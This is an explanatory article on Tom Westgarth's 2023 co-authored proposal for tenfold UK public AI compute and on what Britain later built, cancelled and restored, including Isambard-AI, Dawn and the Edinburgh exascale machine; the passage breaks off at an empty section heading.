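# Tom Westgarth on public compute and sovereign AI capacity in the UK

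## Who Tom Westgarth is and where UK public compute stood in 2023

Tom Westgarth is a technology-policy researcher who argued in 2023 that the British state needed far more computing power of its own for artificial intelligence (AI). He reasoned that computing power drives most progress at the frontier of AI, so a government with little of it can't do research near that frontier or judge what private companies build there. He and three co-authors asked the UK to provide ten times the AI research capacity it had planned, and to demand more of its heaviest users.

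Westgarth was then working at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), the think tank and advisory body founded by the former Labour prime minister. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) made the case under the joint names of Tony Blair and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. Westgarth is the last of its four named authors, after Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips and Luke Stanley.

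### His posts and his signed work

Westgarth worked in general technology policy before joining the institute. An old profile of his, reproduced in upcarta's *Tom Westgarth*, describes him as working on "the politics of technology" for Oxford Insights, a consultancy that advises governments. In 2021 he and Andrew Bennett founded TxP, a community for people interested in both technology and policy. According to Westgarth and Bennett (2025) in *Join the UK Progress Idea Machine*, a manifesto on science and growth followed in 2022, and an essay prize on how to get a "stuck" Britain moving followed in 2023.

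Westgarth first mentioned compute in his signed work in February 2023, and only in passing. Blair and Hague had just published their first joint report, on science and innovation, and he summarised it for an online forum in *Science and tech policy agenda Tony Blair and Lord Hague*. Among other things, the report proposed that the government build general-purpose AI systems for public services, and the supercomputers to run them. In May he welcomed a paper on AI from another think tank, Onward, in a thread that Hawksbee (2023) praised and shared. In it, he listed compute and alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) among the areas policymakers should attend to.

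The June report is the only substantial treatment of compute with his name on it. He shares the credit with three others, so any proposal described as Westgarth's is also theirs. The institute's web edition (Blair and Hague, 2023, *A New National Purpose*) dates the report to 13 June and lists seven further contributors. *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, a first-person summary, appeared on the same forum as his February post. He very probably wrote it, because the writer had worked on both Blair–Hague reports and was "only three years out of uni", but this is inferred rather than taken from a byline.

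ICTlogy's *Westgarth, Tom* lists his next signed paper for the institute as *Governing in the Age of AI* (May 2024), written with Alexander Iosad and D. Railton, on how the state itself might use AI. His bylines therefore place him at TBI from early 2023 to at least mid-2024. In January 2025, on the day the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, Westgarth appealed in his newsletter, *Future 2.0*, for people to help with the "UK Sovereign AI agenda". He later worked at the UK Sovereign AI Unit, which OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) describes as a body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, dating from 2025 and structured as a fund. After government he went to Fractile, a British chip start-up whose expansion the AI minister welcomed in Southern Gazette's *UK chip start-up Fractile unveils a 100 million expansion*.

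TBI published a good deal more on compute in these years, and it would be easy to credit him with all of it. These pieces carry no author's name, so their claims belong to the institute:

- A guest article of December 2022, techUK's *International Collaboration to Prevent the Next Digital Divide* (2022), on the site of the British technology industry's trade body. It announced a "National Compute Index" to compare countries' access to computing power. The June 2023 report mentions the same index as forthcoming, so Westgarth knew of the project, but nothing shows that he wrote the article.
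- The two *State of Compute Access* papers. The institute calls the 2023 edition the first global benchmarking of national compute capacity, and Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) revised its indicators.
- The infrastructure paper of July 2025, Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, on planning, energy and data centres. Sifted's *UK needs 'urgent' AI overhaul to compete, Blair Institute warns* (2025) likewise credits it to the institute and to no individual.

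### What compute is and how people count it

In AI policy, compute means the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips, data centres and electricity needed to provide it. Public compute is the part the state pays for and allocates to researchers, public bodies and firms.

The chips matter because neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, have to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total an enormous number of times. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a chip can do many at once. An ordinary central processor, built for varied tasks, does comparatively few at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), which chipmakers developed for video games, does thousands. Macon-Cooney and colleagues date the turning point to 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition network that relied on GPUs, brought neural networks back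 into favour. An accelerator is any chip specialised for a certain kind of calculation; in AI it is usually a GPU.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. "Flops" can also mean floating-point operations per second, a measure of speed. Dividing the FLOP a training run requires by a machine's speed in FLOP per second gives the time the run takes.

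A model starts training with random settings. It makes predictions about a vast body of examples, and each setting is repeatedly adjusted slightly to reduce the error. Using the finished model is called inference. Outside estimates put the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 at the order of magnitude of 10^25 FLOP. A leading accelerator of 2023 could do about 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision AI uses. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take one chip 317 years, 3,000 chips 39 days, and 30,000 chips about four days. Real runs get perhaps a third of the rated speed, so the 39 days become nearly four months, during which nobody else can use the machine. This is why arguments about public compute are so often about the number of accelerators.

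The compute used in training runs was also growing. Macon-Cooney and colleagues assumed it was doubling about every six months, which would be a millionfold increase in a decade, though they doubted that the pace would fully hold. They also put GPT-4 at about 200 times the compute of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of 2016, but a 200-fold rise in seven years is a doubling only every eleven months. AlphaGo used an unusual amount of compute for its day, which may explain the gap. The difference matters a great deal to a government ordering a supercomputer for delivery in three years, because by then the largest training runs will have grown 64-fold at the faster rate and about tenfold at the slower one.

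### Why an exaflop is not always an exaflop

An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 (a billion billion) operations a second. By convention, these are operations on 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant decimal digits. Scientists who simulate the climate or the flow of air over a wing want this precision because each step of the simulation builds on the previous one, so small rounding errors accumulate.

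Neural networks need far less precision. Training adjusts billions of settings by small amounts, many rounding errors cancel out, and a model works nearly as well when most of its numbers are 16 bits long, or even 8 for much of the work. Chips can process shorter numbers faster for two reasons. First, long multiplication involves multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the circuitry grows roughly with the square of the length, and a designer can fit many short multipliers into the space of one long one. Second, a connection that delivers one 64-bit number can deliver eight 8-bit numbers in the same time, which matters because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Makers of AI accelerators increase this speed advantage by giving most of the arithmetic circuitry to short numbers.

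The choice of precision has a large effect on headline figures. Alam (2024) rates Isambard-AI, the machine that the government later funded in Bristol, at 21 exaflops in 8-bit precision. It has 5,280 chips, so that is about four million billion operations a second for each chip. At 64 bits it falls well short of one exaflop. The same presentation also rates it at 10.4 million "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), which is 10.4 exaflops, or about half the 8-bit figure. The most likely reason for the difference is that chipmakers often double the rating for models in which half the numbers are zeros that the hardware can skip.

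So a machine with 21 "AI exaflops" is not an exascale computer in the usual sense. An exascale computer built from GPUs would also be a very large machine for AI, as well as for science. British announcements from 2023 onwards use both AI exaflops and the usual exascale measure.

### The Future of Compute Review

The UK government first committed to exascale computing in a 2018 roadmap from UK Research and Innovation, the state's main research funder, according to techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). A University of Edinburgh timeline shows that a working group started on the business case in March 2019 and finished a first draft that August. It also shows that the UK had chosen to stay out of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme.

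Work began in June 2022 on an independent review of the compute the UK would need over the next decade. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, chaired it, and its four other members came from techUK, the consultancy Accenture and the universities of Edinburgh and Oxford. The UK Government published the *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* in March 2023.

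The panel found a fragmented system that the state had bought piecemeal, without a long-term plan. Existing machines served AI researchers especially badly, skilled staff were scarce, and access to future EU systems was limited. Other countries were already testing or building exascale computers, while Britain had no machine among the world's 25 fastest.

The panel's best-known figure, 1.3 per cent, is the UK's share of the combined computing power of the Top500 in November 2022. The Top500 is a list of the fastest supercomputers, ranked by their speed at solving equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The panel described the figure as a share of "global compute capacity", which is too broad, because owners enter their machines voluntarily and technology companies leave many of their largest AI clusters off the list. These omissions make the figure poor evidence about AI, though it is good evidence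 that British public science had fallen behind. Counting the missing clusters would probably have lowered the British share, since the biggest belonged to American firms. TBI's guest article for techUK used the same list when it put 60 per cent of the top 500 machines in the United States and China, which is a share of machines rather than of computing power.

The panel argued that the state should fund computing because the cost and risk of the technology would keep private investment from meeting demand on its own. That broad claim is hard to reconcile with Ghahramani's own remark that the trillion-dollar technology companies were all betting heavily on AI. The argument is stronger when limited to academics and smaller firms, who need low-cost computing on demand, because a company has little reason to sell it to them below the market price. Commercial cloud services could meet part of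 this need, and the panel wanted wider access to them too, but it did not think they removed the need for public machines.

The panel made ten recommendations and wanted the government to adopt them as a package. Two concerned large new machines:

- An exascale computer, in phases, with the first phase starting in 2023 and the full system arriving in 2026. The panel preferred phases so that users and software would be ready, and to get value for money.
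- An AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing for AI researchers, by the summer of 2023. Tech Monitor reported the size as 3,000 "top-spec" accelerators.

The rest included a coordinating body, a published roadmap, training, security and international partnerships. Ghahramani conceded in his covering letter that the timing was hard, "during a time of economic and fiscal challenges", but argued that delay would cost more.

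The government promised funding quickly. techUK's *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published* put the commitment at £900 million for exascale and AI computing together, and according to the Edinburgh timeline, the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced it in that month's Budget. The money had to serve both scientists running simulations, who wanted 64-bit speed, and AI researchers, who wanted as many accelerators as possible, soon.

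Westgarth and his co-authors credited the review with making Britain the first country to assess its compute as a whole. They thought 3,000 accelerators were far too few and 2026 was far too late. Three months after the Budget, they asked for 30,000 accelerators, and for exascale capacity within a year.

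## The June 2023 proposal: ten times the compute, with safety conditions

The case that Macon-Cooney and colleagues made for a tenfold increase comes down to three premises:

1. Compute drives capability. The authors accepted that algorithms were improving, but they called the growth in training compute "the primary driver of progress in cutting-edge capability".
2. Britain had planned for far too little of it. The exascale computer due in 2026 would let the whole British state train about one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI did, and scientists in other fields would need the same machine. The 3,000 accelerators planned for AI research came to a tenth of what OpenAI had used on one model.
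3. A state without its own experts can't regulate private laboratories. Most frontier researchers worked for American technology companies, and Whitehall had nobody able to probe what they were building. The authors thought the companies had mostly behaved responsibly, but they did not want to rely on that while competition pushed safety down the list.

The second premise is somewhat overstated. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on an older generation of chips, and the best chips of 2023 were about three times as fast. So 3,000 new ones would have had closer to a third than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used, which is still small for a country that wanted to lead the world.

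The gap between the third premise and the conclusion is bigger. A regulator needs people who understand advanced models, but they might learn enough by examining models that companies have already built, without training their own. The proposal responded to this partly by requesting that kind of access as well. Studying a finished model also takes powerful hardware. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, gave the example of BLOOM, an open language model that needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory just to run. One system large enough to hold it had cost over $199,000 at launch.

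### What they asked for

The demands that followed were specific about machines and much looser about money:

- 30,000 accelerators in the AI Research Resource instead of 3,000, with the government's AI taskforce reviewing the number regularly.
- Exascale capacity within a year instead of by 2026, "renting compute time if necessary".
- Access to frontier models for qualified researchers, through the cloud and through APIs (interfaces that let people use a model without holding a copy of it), plus credits to pay for computing.
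- Extra resources on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway then under construction from London, or of the Labour Party's proposed green investment fund. Ministers were to find the money by reviewing other large commitments, so as not to push up the national debt.

The "ten times" applies only to the accelerators. The exascale machine was to arrive sooner but be no bigger. Officials had been working on the business case for an exascale machine since 2019, so the state had little chance of owning one by mid-2024, and in practice the demand meant renting.

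The proposal uses HS2 as a measure of scale. It doesn't call for cancelling HS2 or name any other project to cut, so "reprioritisation" is easy to agree with but hard to carry out. Most of the money would have gone on decades of scientific infrastructure, talent and research, with AI taking a large share, rather than on chips. Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, the investor Nathan Benaich's notes for the launch panel, mentions a suggestion by the AI company Anthropic that the United States spend $4 billion over three years on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or $40,000 each. At that price, 30,000 GPUs would cost $1.2 billion, or a little under £1 billion, while HS2's estimated cost ran to tens of billions of pounds.

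Benaich agreed that £900 million and 3,000 GPUs were too little, since some corporate laboratories already had ten times as many GPUs. He is sympathetic to the authors, who thank him in their acknowledgements, but he was more sceptical of the fears of catastrophe behind some of the safety proposals. He argued that nobody had shown a path from current systems to one intent on destroying the world.

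### The conditions on heavy users

Compute governance means using control over computing power to influence who develops AI, and how. Macon-Cooney and colleagues distinguished three forms. A government can promote, by giving compute to groups that lack it. It can restrict, by letting only certain groups use very large amounts. Or it can monitor, by tracking where the compute goes. The 30,000 accelerators were promotion, and three further proposals supplied the rest:

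- **Tiered access.** Researchers who wanted more of the public resource would have to accept more outside scrutiny and show that they were using it responsibly.
- **Customer checks.** Companies that sell very large amounts of compute for AI would have to know who was buying, as banks must. They might check buyers against blacklists, or ask whether a buyer would use the compute to abuse human rights.
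- **Reporting of training runs.** Laboratories would tell the government about runs above a threshold, such as the compute used for GPT-4. Compute providers would also report when they helped to run models on a large scale.

The June authors credited these ideas to Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, who had proposed all three conditions, along with API access to frontier models, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. That paper criticised the review for giving the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and no recommendations. The June authors quoted its passage on customer checks at length. They focused on governing compute because it is easier to control than data, algorithms or talent. Its supply is concentrated, anyone can measure it, and chips can't be copied the way software can.

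Tiered access is older still, and comes from evidence that two groups of researchers sent to the review in 2022. Heim and Anderljung gave the fuller reasoning. They argued that the government has to choose between applicants anyway, because compute that one project uses is not available to another. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and a more capable model can do more good and more harm. The size of a request is therefore a rough guide to how much care a project needs, and officials know it before any training starts. The other submission, *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022), combined a tiered system of monitoring with a call for more academic compute, especially for work on safety and on beneficial uses.

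Whittlestone and colleagues argued that the government could give researchers ten times the compute and still restrict its use. The rules would apply only to a handful of very large users, they said, and a government that had the worst risks under control could move faster everywhere else. This argument holds for most academics, who would never reach the upper tiers. But tiered access alone does little about frontier AI companies, because they don't need public compute. Customer checks and reporting are the conditions that would affect those companies.

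None of the three would catch harm that needs little compute. The June proposal itself noted that Stanford researchers had used LLaMA, a leaked model from Meta, to build something like GPT-3 for $600. Heim and Anderljung described a drug-discovery system whose makers used it to search for poisons, and it found molecules it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Specialised systems like that need a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier language model. Heim and Anderljung proposed keeping such models behind an API, where the provider can monitor and limit their use, and the June proposal called for the public resource to host models in this way.

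Benaich also warned that established companies might favour licensing because it would hurt their open-source competitors. The worry is fair, since staff of OpenAI and Anthropic helped to write the proposals for compute governance. But reporting rules that start at GPT-4's scale would have applied first to those two companies, and hardly at all to small competitors. A licence would be a greater burden, but Whittlestone and colleagues mentioned one only as a future possibility.

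The conditions are also worded much more weakly than the compute demands. The government "should" build the machines, but regulators should only "explore" tiered access, and laboratories should be "required or encouraged" to report. The first regulator named is the competition authority, an odd choice for deciding who gets time on a research computer. A minister could have accepted the whole proposal and still built the computers with no conditions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, later also recommended that governments explore conditions on access to public compute.

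### Sentinel and the institute that followed

Sentinel was the authors' placeholder name for a national laboratory for AI safety, which would take over the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's existing national centre. They gave it three aims:

- Develop ways to interrogate, interpret and contain the most capable models, and work out regulation alongside them.
- Keep Britain and its partners close enough to the frontier to get trustworthy advice. Sentinel might judge, for instance, whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown. It was not to push capabilities forward without matching progress on safety.
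- Support other kinds of AI, particularly algorithms that people can understand and control, because companies were concentrating on large language models.

A safety laboratory with these aims would need so much compute because it would have to train large models to find out whether a safer kind of algorithm still works at scale. Testing a finished model takes relatively little compute.

The proposal also set four conditions for the laboratory, and predicted that it would fail if the government broke any of them. The laboratory needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, with DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google's other AI team given as a benchmark. It needed the freedom to hire and act that Parliament had given ARIA, the state's agency for high-risk research. It had to be led by a technical expert, and its security had to be good enough to prevent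 dangerous models from leaking and hostile governments from getting in. The proposal argued that funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter globally.

In November 2023 the government created the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). It grew out of an AI taskforce that ministers had announced two months before the June paper, so its resemblance to Sentinel is poor evidence that Westgarth and his co-authors led the government to create it.

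AISI's remit covers the first aim and much of the second. It tests advanced models and advises the government on their risks, but ministers did not set it up to invent alternatives to large language models. Its budget is far smaller than the authors wanted. The taskforce began with £100 million in total, which they had already said was less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual spending. The institute has since run on tens of millions a year. It does get time on Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol.

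Sentinel and AISI differ most in their powers. Sentinel was to become the "brain" of a British regulator and eventually an international one. Companies would hand over their code voluntarily at first, and perhaps later by law, and might have to pass Sentinel's tests before selling powerful models to member governments. AISI has no such authority. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman explain in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that Britain set up an institute to monitor risks but held back from regulating frontier development. Labour promised to regulate it when the party took office in 2024, but had not done so by July 2025.

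AISI's access to models has therefore depended on what companies agree to give. In a forum discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which Anthropic released in 2024, one commenter inferred from what Anthropic had published that the institute had received only the shallowest access. DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off a model's safety filters. The difference matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in testing may still comply once users find a way round the refusal. The commenter was an outsider judging a single release, so the example shows how a voluntary system can fall short but is weak evidence about AISI's access since.

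Still, even partial funding seems useful. Ritchie and colleagues describe Britain as a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts, and it reached that position with a small fraction of DeepMind's budget and no power to compel anyone.

### Whether a public machine could keep up

Chips age quickly, which is an obvious reason not to spend £1 billion on them. Heim and Anderljung reported that the computing power a pound buys in GPUs doubles about every two and a half years, so the same machine would cost a quarter as much after five years. The growth of training runs is a far bigger problem. At the growth rate assumed in the June proposal, the largest runs would be about a thousand times bigger after five years, and a machine that matched the frontier when it opened would be far behind.

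Company spending followed a similar pattern. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million, or roughly £350 million, on compute and infrastructure in 2023. The British government promised more than twice as much that year, £900 million, though spread over several years. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion. So the authors were right that the chance to catch up was brief, and a single purchase of 30,000 accelerators would not have kept it open for long.

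The proposal partly answered this objection by building in flexibility, with regular reviews of the accelerator count and the option to rent. Governments like long contracts and outright purchase because these look cheaper, but the proposal called such savings "inflexibility discounts" and described them as risky when technology changes this fast. Renting also has drawbacks, because the state pays the owner's profit and depends on a supplier who may have more valuable customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute has suggested a compromise for public compute, with long-term targets and funding but freedom over how to meet the targets.

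Heim and Anderljung had asked whether researchers would do better with cash than with compute. A scientist may know better than a central planner whether a project needs chips, data or another colleague. But university purchasing rules can make compute hard to buy, and a national buyer can negotiate lower prices. They left the question open and urged the review to look into it. The June proposal did not address it, although it did call for cloud credits, which researchers can spend only on compute.

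### Compute or algorithms

The first premise has been challenged the most since 2023. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. This is notable because Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was an early advocate of scaling up compute. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

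His colleague Sam McCandlish said on the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports. That is at most about five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, roughly 2 × 10^25. Had training compute doubled every six months since 2022, the largest runs would by now use about 256 times as much as GPT-4. This is one company's account of most of its models, and its largest may well have used more. Even so, the growth rate that made 3,000 accelerators look far too few was a poor guide to what a frontier model would need.

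Better algorithms also reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold each year, or roughly 1,300-fold over four years. Other estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older figure of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and finds 16- to 60-fold a year for models that caught up with existing capabilities between 2023 and 2025. On any of these figures, a British machine with GPT-4's training compute could produce a much better model than GPT-4 by 2026, provided its users had the right algorithms.

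The June 2023 proposal partly covered this possibility. It said that better algorithms would get more out of existing compute, and that large language models might not lead to general intelligence without fundamental advances. It was wrong about the relative size of the two effects, at least for recent years, but this weakens its case less than it might seem, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

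Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Compute here means what researchers use for experiments, not for one big training run. Under this formula, the tenfold increase in compute demanded in June would give about 2.8 times the progress with the same number of researchers. Ten times the researchers with the same compute would give about 3.5 times the progress, and ten times both would give ten times. The exponents are rough and describe a commercial laboratory, so I would not rely on the exact figures. But they fit the June proposal's emphasis on recruiting people as well as buying chips.

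Scale also matters for the experiments. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little in small models and become useful only in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique saves a tenth of the effort at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A university group with only enough compute for the smaller run would probably discard the idea.

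The shift towards algorithms is a bigger problem for reporting training runs, since a threshold set in FLOP catches fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26, which many of the 2026 Claude models would fall below. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as the size of the run. Westgarth and his co-authors' 2023 example, the compute used for GPT-4, is about a fifth of California's threshold on that same estimate, and has so far held up better.

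The UK could have bought the same chips as a frontier laboratory, but it would still have had to hire people who knew the methods, or rediscover them. Anthropic, for example, has not published which new algorithms went into each Claude model, or how much each one helped.

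## What was built, cancelled and restored: Isambard-AI, Dawn and the Edinburgh supercomputer

In its first round of buying, the British government paid for about 6,500 accelerators for AI research, twice the number the Future of Compute Review had recommended but about a fifth of what Westgarth and his co-authors wanted. The University of Cambridge put some of the chips into a supercomputer called Dawn, and the University of Bristol put the rest into Isambard-AI. Together the two machines formed the AI Research Resource (AIRR). *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) puts the cost of this first stage at £250 million.

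Dawn, with about a thousand Intel chips, was the smaller machine and opened first. Isambard-AI cost £225 million and came in two phases. The first phase, with 168 Nvidia chips, was ready in summer 2024. According to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*, almost 60 research projects used around 100,000 chip-hours between January and early June 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, switched on the full machine in July 2025. It has 5,448 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. At that size, it can do 100,000 chip-hours of work in about eighteen hours. Each chip is a GH200, which joins a central processor to one of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

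The review had asked for the AIRR by summer 2023, which left only a few months to choose sites and buy chips. Isambard-AI opened two years after that date. Salmon reports that London Economics, the consultancy that evaluated the programme for the government, called the speed of the work "remarkable" compared with the years that public infrastructure usually takes.

Isambard-AI entered the Top500 in eleventh place in June 2025. TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* gives its 64-bit speed as 216.5 petaflops, or about a fifth of an exaflop. By November 2026 Isambard-AI had fallen to 15th, and Dawn had fallen from 92nd to 117th in a year.

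### The August 2024 decision

In October 2023 the Conservative government chose the University of Edinburgh to host the exascale computer, at a cost of £800 million. Data Center Dynamics reports that it was due to go live in 2025. Ministers also promised the AIRR another £500 million. Labour won the July 2024 general election, and on 2 August the new government announced that it would fund neither. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. The AIRR kept the money it had already received, which UKTN's *Labour shelves £1.3bn Tory-pledged AI compute projects* puts at £300 million, so work at Bristol continued.

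Ministers said the money had never been in the department's budget. Kyle told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports. The Conservatives gave two conflicting answers. Andrew Griffith, the shadow science minister, called "unfunded" a misrepresentation, saying the plan had always been to account for the spending in the autumn 2024 Budget. Alan Mak, the shadow technology secretary, told MPs in May 2025 that the Conservatives had "fully funded" the project, according to *Funding for Edinburgh's supercomputer 'never existed', says technology secretary* (Villegas, 2025).

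Griffith effectively concedes most of Labour's point, since money that awaits a future Budget isn't in the current one. On his account, Labour declined to provide money its predecessors had promised, rather than taking away money the department already had. But Kyle overstated his case, because the previous government had picked a site and a university had put up a building because of the promise.

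An unnamed government figure also told the Financial Times that the machine made "little strategic sense" because it would mainly run scientific simulations rather than AI, and The Herald repeated the claim. That reason can't explain why the government also dropped £500 million in funding for the AIRR, which was only for AI, while a shortage of money explains both decisions.

The strategic argument also assumes that simulation and AI need different machines. In *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (2024), Peter Coveney, who models blood flow at University College London, and Roger Highfield of the Science Museum pointed out that some simulations already run on more than 40,000 GPUs. They complained that officials at Bristol had made the same assumption and kept simulation researchers "at arm's length" from Isambard-AI, although its chips would have suited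 their work.

Their main complaint was stop-go funding. They wrote that the United States, China, Japan and others had spent more than a decade preparing for exascale machines, while Britain made and dropped plans as ministers changed. John Womersley, a former research council head who was by then advising Edinburgh, told Times Higher Education that the decision, like the cancellation of part of HS2, signalled that the Treasury was in charge. Womersley's role gave him an interest in the machine, and Coveney needs such machines for his own work, but the merit of the complaint doesn't depend on their interests. A supercomputer needs a building, a power supply and trained staff years before it produces anything, and the £31 million building stood empty.

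Coveney and Highfield were less convincing when they dismissed the alternative, cloud computing, as "nowhere near powerful enough". Eagle, a system in Microsoft's commercial cloud, ranked fifth in the world in June 2025 and was more than two and a half times as fast as Isambard-AI. Their worries about cost and confidential data are more convincing.

Womersley wanted the exascale machine but warned against spending too much on the most powerful machines. For every problem that needs the whole of such a machine, he said, ten need a tenth of it and a hundred need a hundredth. Taken literally, this means each group of problems needs the same total amount of computing, which would justify spending about a third of the money on the biggest machine. A big machine can also run small jobs, while several small machines can't easily be combined to run a large one. But the fast network that links a big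 machine's thousands of chips is expensive, and small jobs waste it.

Westgarth seems to have made no public comment on the cancellation, which went against the June 2023 proposal for exascale capacity within a year. The Tony Blair Institute later called the renewed plan to expand the AIRR a huge opportunity for British science, but warned that the results would depend on the rest of the research system.

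### Twenty times more by 2030

In January 2025, the government committed in its AI Opportunities Action Plan to expanding the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. Funding followed in June, when the spending review provided about £1 billion for the expansion. Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025) reported that the Edinburgh machine would also return, with up to £750 million. This was £50 million less than the budget of the plan Labour had dropped ten months earlier.

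The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published on the day Isambard-AI opened, put the target for the AIRR at 420 AI exaflops by 2030, up from 21 in 2025. Officials planned to buy both supercomputers and cloud services, partly through partnerships with private companies, and expected annual spending to pass £300 million in 2029. techUK welcomed the roadmap's direction but found too little detail on how the parts would fit together.

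The budget is tight but could be enough. Isambard-AI cost about £10.7 million per AI exaflop. Buying another 399 exaflops for £1 billion would require a price of about £2.5 million each, roughly a quarter of what Isambard-AI cost. If computing per pound keeps doubling every two and a half years, the rate Heim and Anderljung reported in 2022, the price will not fall that far until 2030. The government therefore gets more computing for its money by buying late, which fits its spending plan but leaves researchers waiting.

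The target could also be easier to meet because the roadmap doesn't specify a precision. The figure of 21 exaflops is for 8-bit operations, but newer chips can do 4-bit operations about twice as fast, so officials could roughly double the capacity they report for those chips by counting 4-bit operations instead.

Twentyfold growth in five years means doubling about every fourteen months. The roadmap predicts that demand for compute at the frontier will rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If both figures proved correct, the AIRR would be 500 times smaller relative to the frontier in 2030 than in 2025. Most of the AIRR's users don't need to match the largest companies, though the gap would be a failure if that were the aim.

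Part of the expansion arrived in June 2026, when Cambridge launched Zenith, a £36 million upgrade to Dawn with about six times its performance, according to Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*. The same week, the government announced a new £750 million AIRR machine with several kinds of chip, funded separately from Edinburgh's £750 million. Hazell gives 2030 as the new machine's opening date, and EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that a first phase should start in early 2028. Fractile, which Westgarth joined after leaving government, is one of the three British firms supplying chips for that phase.

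Builders also broke ground at Edinburgh in June 2026. In *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, promises a machine with exascale speed, about fifty times that of ARCHER2, the national machine it will replace. EPCC opened the competition to supply the computer at the end of July, expects to name a winner in early 2027, and plans to start the service in the first quarter of 2028. The roadmap had set the start for 2027, and the original plan for 2025. The service is therefore about three years behind the original plan, and the ten-month pause may not account for all of the delay.

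ARCHER2 will close in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement arrives, according to EPCC's autumn newsletter (2026). Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called the decision by UK Research and Innovation inexplicable. He did see one benefit in the long delay, since it has given scientists time to adapt their software to GPUs.

### How long a GPT-4 would take

The AIRR is now big enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, if everyone else gets off it. The time a run takes is:

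days = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia rates the A100, the chip of GPT-4's generation, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the H100 at 989 trillion. A well-run training run might reach 40 per cent of those speeds.

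| Machine | Peak 16-bit speed | Days for a GPT-4-scale run |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 A100s | 0.94 exaflops | 618 |
| 30,000 A100s | 9.4 exaflops | 62 |
| Isambard-AI (5,448 GH200s) | 5.4 exaflops | 107 |

NVIDIA quotes 21 exaflops for Isambard-AI, about four times the figure in the table, because it counts operations on 8-bit numbers and assumes the chips skip calculations involving zeros.

By this measure, Isambard-AI is equivalent to about 17,000 A100s, more than half of the 30,000 accelerators in the June 2023 proposal. This comparison favours the government, because the H100 was the best chip on sale in June 2023, and 30,000 H100s would have finished in 20 days.

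Sharing the machine affects training time far more than the choice of chip does. A GPT-4-scale run would take all of Isambard-AI for three and a half months. A project with a tenth of the machine would need 1,074 days, or almost three years, and its model would be badly out of date by then. British universities have run 414 projects on the AIRR. If that many shared Isambard-AI equally, each would have 13 chips and need about 122 years, though nobody runs the machine that way. In practice, a national machine that serves hundreds of projects trains much smaller models, or adapts models that others have trained.

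### Who gets the time

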